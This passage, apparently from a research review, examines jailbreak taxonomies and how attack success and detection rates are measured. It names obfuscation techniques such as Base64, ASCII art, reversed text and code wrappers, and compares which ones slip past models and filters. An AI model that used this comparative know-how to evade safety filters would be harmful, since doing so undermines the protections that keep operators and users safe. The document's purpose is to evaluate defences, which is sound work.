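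Damianakis and Psounis would add a class to their existing six only if it works in a way that no existing class covers, cannot be expressed as a technique of an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources, and calls for a different kind of defence. They compared their taxonomy with 44 earlier schemes, which have 1,488 categories in all. None needed a seventh class, though 709 of the categories described something outside the taxonomy, such as the attacker's goal. This is weaker evidence for the six classes than it seems, because an instruction that fits no other class automatically counts as instruction manipulation, which makes a seventh class less likely to be needed.

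### Many narrow categories or a few broad ones

Different attacks need different fixes, which is the best argument for detailed labels. CrowdStrike points out that a single incident can combine an indirect injection, a false boundary marker and unusual synonyms, so the label "prompt injection" isn't enough to improve the defences. The Italian results support this, because a developer who saw only the 11.9% success rate for goal conflict wouldn't know that prefix injection was far more successful, and might work on the wrong defence.

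Detailed labels are also more flexible, because a team can later combine Base64, hexadecimal and ROT13 into "encoding" but would have to go back to the prompts to divide "encoding" again.

Lu argues for fewer categories because a taxonomy with an entry for every possible pattern becomes too noisy to help defenders. Lu wants techniques to be meaningful, observable and useful for testing or defence. Narrow categories also contain few examples. Giarrusso and colleagues had 185 successes across 50 techniques, so many techniques must have had too few successes for a reliable rate.

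Agreement tends to fall as the labels get finer, as it did between classes and techniques when Claude and Damianakis labelled the same texts. This is partly because finer labels give labellers more ways to disagree. If one labeller calls the Cyrillic "е" in "hello" surface obfuscation and another calls it linguistic encoding, they disagree about the technique but agree about the family. Merging categories can remove such disagreements but can't create new ones. Merging every category into one would produce perfect agreement but no information, so higher agreement alone doesn't justify a shorter list.

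Whether a labeller can check a category against the text probably matters more than how broad the category is. Narrow categories are not always harder to apply, as the results for keylogging and malware suggest. "Base64" is very narrow, but a labeller can check it by decoding the string. "Cognitive overload" is broad, and a labeller has to guess what happened inside the model to apply it. By this standard, HiddenLayer had better reasons for dropping zero-shot prompting than ASCII art, which anyone can recognise on a page.

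A team can use more than one level of labels. CrowdStrike says it keeps a few broad classes on top of its long list because they are quick to teach and make incidents easy to sort. To decide which level to use for published success rates, a team could have two people independently label the same hundred or so attacks, calculate kappa for each category, and publish separate rates only for techniques on which the two labelers agreed well. For the rest, it could report the family's rate and keep the finer labels, with the words that justified them, for anyone who wants to check.

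## What attack and detection rates by category show

A statement such as "encoding attacks succeed 34% of the time" would be hard to interpret even if every labeller agreed on which prompts use encoding. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, Base64 attacks succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A reader would need to know the model, which encodings the attackers used, how many attempts they had, and who decided what counted as success.

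### What a success rate measures

Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate isn't a property of an attack. It belongs to a combination of a model M, an attack A, a defence D, a sample of requests S and a judge J. For any such combination, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1 / |S|) × Σ Y(s)

where |S| is the number of requests, and Y(s) is 1 if the judge labels the answer to request s harmful and 0 if it doesn't. If a tester sends a chatbot 50 forbidden requests in Base64 and the judge labels 17 answers harmful, the rate is 17/50 = 34%. Adding a filter or choosing different requests would produce a different quantity, even though the attack was still Base64.

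Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is measured accurately. In a medical trial, for example, nobody would compare the two-year survival rate on one drug with the three-year rate on another, however many patients took part. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses this distinction between comparability and accuracy to separate choices about the number of attempts from errors by the judge.

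An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working on any request. The success rate is 10% with one attempt, but 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65% if the attacker gets ten attempts and needs only one success. If the attack instead always works on a tenth of the requests and never on the others, ten attempts still give 10%. A reader therefore can't convert a one-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate without knowing how success varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that making a model's word choice more random barely changed the average one-attempt rate, except at the highest settings, but made the chances for individual requests vary much more.

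Comparisons between categories can hide differences in the number of queries each attack was allowed. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPTFUZZER, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt, was allowed up to ten queries per request, while several of the encoding attacks were allowed one.

### When an attack makes answers less harmful

Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests. Six of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were black-box, meaning the testers could reach them only through a company's interface. The other five were white-box models, small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B that the testers ran themselves. Because some attacks and defences need access to a model's internals, only 1,662 combinations were possible, which produced 166,200 answers. Three automated judges labelled each answer,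 and the main one, GPT-4.1 mini, read the answer without the request.

The researchers also sent each request in plain English to see what the attack changed. These are the averages, with no defence, for the 16 attacks that work on both groups of models.

| Share of requests | Black-box models | White-box models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Harmful only after the attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
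| Harmful only before the attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The last row is the attack success rate. Apart from rounding, it equals the first row plus the second minus the third, so an attack can lower the rate if it spoils more harmful answers than it produces.

Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% of the rewritten ones, while GPT-4.1's rate rose from 12.0% to 38.9%. Comparing only the rates on rewritten requests would make Ministral-8B look like the safer model, even though an attacker could get harmful answers from it more often by asking directly.

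Hong and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models failing to carry out the rewritten task. In one example, Ministral-8B returned nothing when it had to reconstruct reversed text. In another, Qwen3-8B worked out a word drawn in ASCII art but didn't go on to fulfill the request. Both cases count the same as a refusal in the success rate.

Failed decoding can't explain all the losses, though. Phi-4 answered one plain request but explicitly refused the ASCII-art version, perhaps because the odd form made it more likely to treat the request as harmful. GCG prompts need no decoding, since the attack adds a string of apparent nonsense to a readable request, yet GCG spoiled 31.7% of answers on the white-box models, more than any other attack in the study.

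The gap between 4.2% and 20.3% also exaggerates the difference between the groups, because an attack can only eliminate a harmful answer if the model gave one to the plain request. Attacks eliminated 4.2/10.3 = 41% of the black-box models' harmful answers and 20.3/36.0 = 56% of the white-box models'. The same correction reveals a difference between the nearly equal rates in the second row. Among requests that had not produced a harmful answer in plain English, attacks succeeded on 20.4/89.7 = 23% for black-box models and 21.2/64.0 = 33% for white-box models. The white-box models were therefore worse at resisting attacks, as well as more likely to give harmful answers without one.

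A tester can check whether a model can decode a disguised request by sending a harmless one in the same disguise. If the model can't answer a harmless request in Base64, a low attack success rate for harmful Base64 requests is little evidence that the model is safe. The harmless requests should be about as long and difficult as the harmful ones, because a model that can decode short, simple requests might still fail on longer or more complicated ones.

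### Category averages that depend on one method

Hong and colleagues classify five attacks as prompt transformation and obfuscation. These are the attacks' success rates without a defence, averaged within each group of models.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Black-box models | White-box models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | Reverses it and frames it as a coding task | 56.3% | 46.2% |
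| CodeAttack | Hides it in a Python program | 39.2% | 38.4% |
| FlipAttack | Reverses its text | 33.8% | 53.0% |
| ArtPrompt | Draws a sensitive word in ASCII art | 17.7% | 25.0% |
| Multilingual attack | Translates it into Spanish or French | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| Average of the five | | 31.2% | 36.2% |

In the black-box column, obfuscation attacks succeed 31% of the time overall, but only FlipAttack has a rate close to that. The multilingual attack succeeded slightly less often than asking in plain English, which worked 10.3% of the time. It used two languages with plenty of training text, so its result can't be applied to Zulu or Yoruba.

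Even a single attack's success rate can vary widely between models. CodeChameleon succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4.1, while the most successful attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded 42% of the time.

With defences on, transformation attacks averaged a 14.0% success rate on black-box models, 2.3 percentage points above attacks in which a language model searches for a good prompt. Without CodeChameleon, transformation attacks fell 1.7 points behind. On white-box models, the search attacks led by 3.9 points, but without GPTFUZZER they trailed by 2.0. Either ranking could have been different if the researchers had picked one other paper to reproduce. They favoured universal methods with public code that they could adapt, which is sensible for a fair test but doesn't produce a representative sample of all encoding attacks.

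The details of a single method can matter as much as the choice of method, though a catalogue would give every variant the same label. ABJAttack uses an assistant model to turn a request into a character profile, which the target model must then analyse. Against Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 27% of the time when Qwen3-8B was also the assistant and 61% when the assistant was Vicuna-13B, an older chat model without strong training to refuse. With GPT-5.2, a far more capable assistant that refused to write 14% of the profiles, it succeeded 42% of the time. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the four assistants tested produced a successful attack.

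To choose their test requests, Hong and colleagues sent 300 harmful requests to 29 models without any attack. They kept the 50 that most often produced harmful answers, to challenge defences, and the 50 that least often did, to challenge attacks. Because the middle 200 were left out, the success rates don't estimate how often attacks would work on a typical harmful request.

### How the judge changes the rate

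The simplest of the three judges looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. It can therefore count an attack as successful even when the model failed to decode the prompt. In one case, Yi-1.5-6B misread a word in ASCII art and gave harmless advice about supporting children. The phrase judge labelled the answer harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, while the other two judges labelled it safe. The phrase judge can also miss harmful answers that contain a phrase on its list.

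One of the defences, an output filter, also used this phrase check. It replaced answers that contained no refusal phrase, along with any that contained words such as "weapon" or "virus". The filter cut the average attack success rate on black-box models from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of any defence on those models. But accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points because the filter also replaced many ordinary answers.

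The second judge, HarmBench, is a classifier that receives an answer and a description of the forbidden behaviour. Hong and colleagues tested how much the description matters by giving HarmBench the same saved ABJAttack answers twice, once with the original request as the description and once with the full attack prompt. Of the 100 answers produced with Vicuna's help, HarmBench labelled 18% harmful with the original request and 89% with the attack prompt. GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the answers, labelled 61% harmful. Across the four assistants, changing the description shifted HarmBench's rate by 71 to 87 percentage points.

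Either description can lead the judge to score an answer wrongly. The attack prompt asks for an analysis of a suspicious character, so the judge may count a harmless analysis as compliance with a harmful request. The original request doesn't mention a character, so the judge may miss forbidden information that the answer provides indirectly. Hong and colleagues had no human labels to show which rate was most accurate. They chose the answer-only judge as their main measure, but it can't check whether a harmful-looking answer is relevant to the request.

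The choice of judge can change whether a defence appears to work. RPO adds an optimised safety instruction to each prompt. With RPO, the measured attack success rate rose by 3.2 points with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, showed no clear change with HarmBench, and fell by 2.0 points with the phrase judge.

Judges' errors don't affect all categories equally. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a judge's false positives directly inflate the success rate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes. The rate it reports will be

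reported rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.1 × (1 − true rate)

If encoding actually succeeds 5% of the time and role play 30%, the judge will report 14% for encoding and 34% for role play. Role play would then be six times as successful as encoding but appear less than two and a half times as successful. The distortion would be worse if the judge made more mistakes on encoded answers than on ordinary ones. Reported rates also depend on how success is defined. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* counts partial successes as successes when it reduces human labels to two classes.

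### Detection rates by technique

A detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, whether or not the attacks would have worked. Waibl and colleagues left target models out of BELLS-O because a filter should block anything that could be dangerous. The benchmark covers 33 detection systems, but the researchers ran only 19 on jailbreaks. Five were specialised detectors of jailbreaks or prompt injection, and 14 were general language models given a short instruction to say whether a prompt was harmful.

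Waibl and colleagues built their own jailbreak set from 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They rewrote each request in nine ways. Eight each used a single technique, and the ninth used one of five psychological techniques, such as role play or claimed authority. Dropping 74 failed translations left 6,406 prompts, of which 899 were harmless requests in attack form.

The next table gives the median detection rate for five of the nine groups, followed by the median false-positive rate on harmless requests in the same form.

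| Technique | All 19 systems | 14 general models | 5 specialised detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 77.7% / 2.3% | 91.4% / 2.1% | 54.7% / 43.0% |
| Low-resource language | 73.9% / 0.0% | 80.2% / 0.0% | 16.6% / 8.1% |
| Structural obfuscation | 96.0% / 46.0% | 96.2% / 43.5% | 89.4% / 82.0% |
| ASCII art | 11.6% / 1.0% | 10.1% / 0.5% | 43.1% / 44.0% |
| Psychological techniques | 85.3% / 20.0% | 85.9% / 16.8% | 70.5% / 70.0% |

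Structural obfuscation, which here means placing a request inside JSON, XML or Markdown, had the highest detection rate of any technique. But the typical system also flagged nearly half of the harmless requests in those formats, so the format itself may explain much of the high detection rate.

The same problem appears in individual systems' results on encoded requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 99.5% of harmful encoded requests and GPT-5.2 detected 93.9%, but Claude also flagged 91.9% of harmless encoded requests as harmful, while GPT-5.2 flagged none. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Waibl and colleagues counted replies stopped by Anthropic's own safety classifier as "harmful" verdicts. Leaving out those stops would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's average false-positive rate on jailbreak tests from 25.6% to 14.2%.

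The encoding category mixes Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Morse code and Braille, and a detector may read some better than others. GPT-5-mini caught 29.0% of attacks in the category, but that figure doesn't show whether it missed some attacks in every encoding or all attacks in a few.

ASCII art had the lowest median detection rate of any technique. LLM Guard, a specialised detector, caught every ASCII art attack but also flagged all 100 harmless drawings, so it was evidently responding to the drawing rather than the request. Most general models let almost all the drawings through, harmful or harmless, probably because they couldn't read them.

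ASCII art isn't necessarily the most dangerous technique, because an attack on a filtered chatbot has to get past the filter and then obtain a harmful answer. Waibl and colleagues turned entire requests into ASCII art, whereas ArtPrompt draws only sensitive words, and a chatbot may be no better than the filter at reading a whole page of it. A typical system in BELLS-O missed 88% of the ASCII art and 22% of the encoded requests. If the chatbot answered 2% of the ASCII art that got through and 20% of the encoded requests, the overall success rates would be 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 1.8% for ASCII art and 0.22 × 0.20 ≈ 4.4% for encoding. The 2% and 20% are invented, because neither study measured both steps on the same prompts.

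### Is a harmless request in an attack wrapper an attack?

On the three jailbreak datasets that contained harmless prompts, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. These harmless prompts all looked like attacks. Waibl and colleagues labelled them benign to test whether detectors recognise harmful intent, by which they mean whether the request itself is harmful. This is a narrower sense of intent than the result an attacker wants.

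A detector of form has a different job, which is to recognise the wrapper. The correct answers differ in two of four cases:

| Prompt | Detector of form | Detector of harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, plain | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless request, wrapped | Flag | Pass |
| Harmful request, plain | Pass | Flag |
| Harmful request, wrapped | Flag | Flag |

Changing the labels can change which detector looks better. On the in-house set, Lakera Guard, a specialised detector, caught 85.7% of harmful requests and flagged 53.6% of harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 84.4% of harmful requests and flagged only 7.8% of harmless ones, so it was clearly better at detecting harmful intent. If every wrapped prompt counted as an attack, all 6,406 prompts would be attacks, and Lakera Guard would have detected about 81% of them, compared with about 74% for GPT-5.2.

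Other results suggest that the specialised detectors do rely heavily on form. In one technique, harmless questions and answers lead up to a harmful question, so the prompt looks like an ordinary list. The median specialised detector caught 5.6% of these prompts, while the median general model caught 91.7%. Waibl and colleagues also tested prompts that combined several disguises. Specialised detectors caught 58.9% of attacks with one component and 78.8% of those with three or more, but their false-positive rate rose from 51.7% to 76.6%. Form also affected the general models, whose false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 23.2%. These false-positive rates are less certain than they look, because all the harmless prompts in that test wrapped the same sentence.

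The benchmark's prompt-injection test effectively uses the opposite rule, under which an injected instruction can be an attack even if it asks for something harmless. One of the two datasets contains many of these low-harm injections. The general models still had instructions to look for harm, and the benchmark counted a verdict of "not harmful" as a miss. GPT-5.2 detected 36.5% of the injections in that dataset. PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught 85.2% with no false positives among 399 harmless prompts, though it had flagged more than half of the harmless requests in the in-house jailbreak set.

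Which rule is better depends on what the operator is protecting. If a schoolchild asks a chatbot in leetspeak where the library is, blocking the message has no benefit. If an email to an AI assistant contains a forged system message, the operator would probably want to know even if the email only asks for a song, because the next one might ask for the contents of the inbox. An attacker may also use a harmless request to test a wrapper before putting a different request in it.

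A dataset can serve both purposes if it records separately whether a prompt has a wrapper and whether the request inside is harmful. Testers could then score each detector on what it is meant to detect. They would also need to include harmful requests without wrappers, since a detector that looks only for wrappers should pass those through for another filter to catch.

### How the mix of categories changes a score

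A detector's overall detection rate is the average of its rates for each category, weighted by how many prompts the test contains from each. Changing the weights can reverse which of two detectors scores higher, even if neither detector changes. The first two rows below are results from BELLS-O, and the last two apply those results to invented tests of 100 prompts.

| | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
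| Detection of low-resource languages | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| Detection of ASCII art | 11.6% | 43.7% |
| Overall, 90 translations and 10 drawings | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Overall, 50 translations and 50 drawings | 50.2% | 63.6% |

GPT-5.2's overall score on the test made up mostly of translations is 0.9 × 88.8 + 0.1 × 11.6 = 81.1, which puts it ahead. On the evenly divided test, it trails by more than 13 points. False-positive rates also depend on the mix. Grok flagged 24 of 100 harmless drawings but only one of 99 harmless translations, so a larger share of drawings would raise its false-positive rate along with its detection rate.

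BELLS-O's own scores depend on a similar choice, because Waibl and colleagues gave each of the nine groups the same number of prompts, apart from the failed translations. The five psychological techniques share one group because their prompts were expensive to produce, so together they count as much as ASCII art alone. With the same verdicts on every prompt but equal weight for each of the 13 techniques, GPT-5.2's detection rate would have been about 88% instead of 84%, and PIGuard's about 65% instead of 54%. PIGuard would gain more because it caught 91.3% of the psychological attacks but did badly on several other techniques.

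Testing categories in equal shares is a reasonable way to find weak spots, but it doesn't predict how many attacks a detector will stop in use. For example, most of the jailbreak methods that Unit 42 found on web pages were social engineering, which is a very different mix from nine equal groups. An operator with separate rates for each category can weight them to match the attacks its own system receives. The weights will need updating, because attackers who discover that a filter can't read ASCII art have a reason to send more of it if the model behind the filter can read it.
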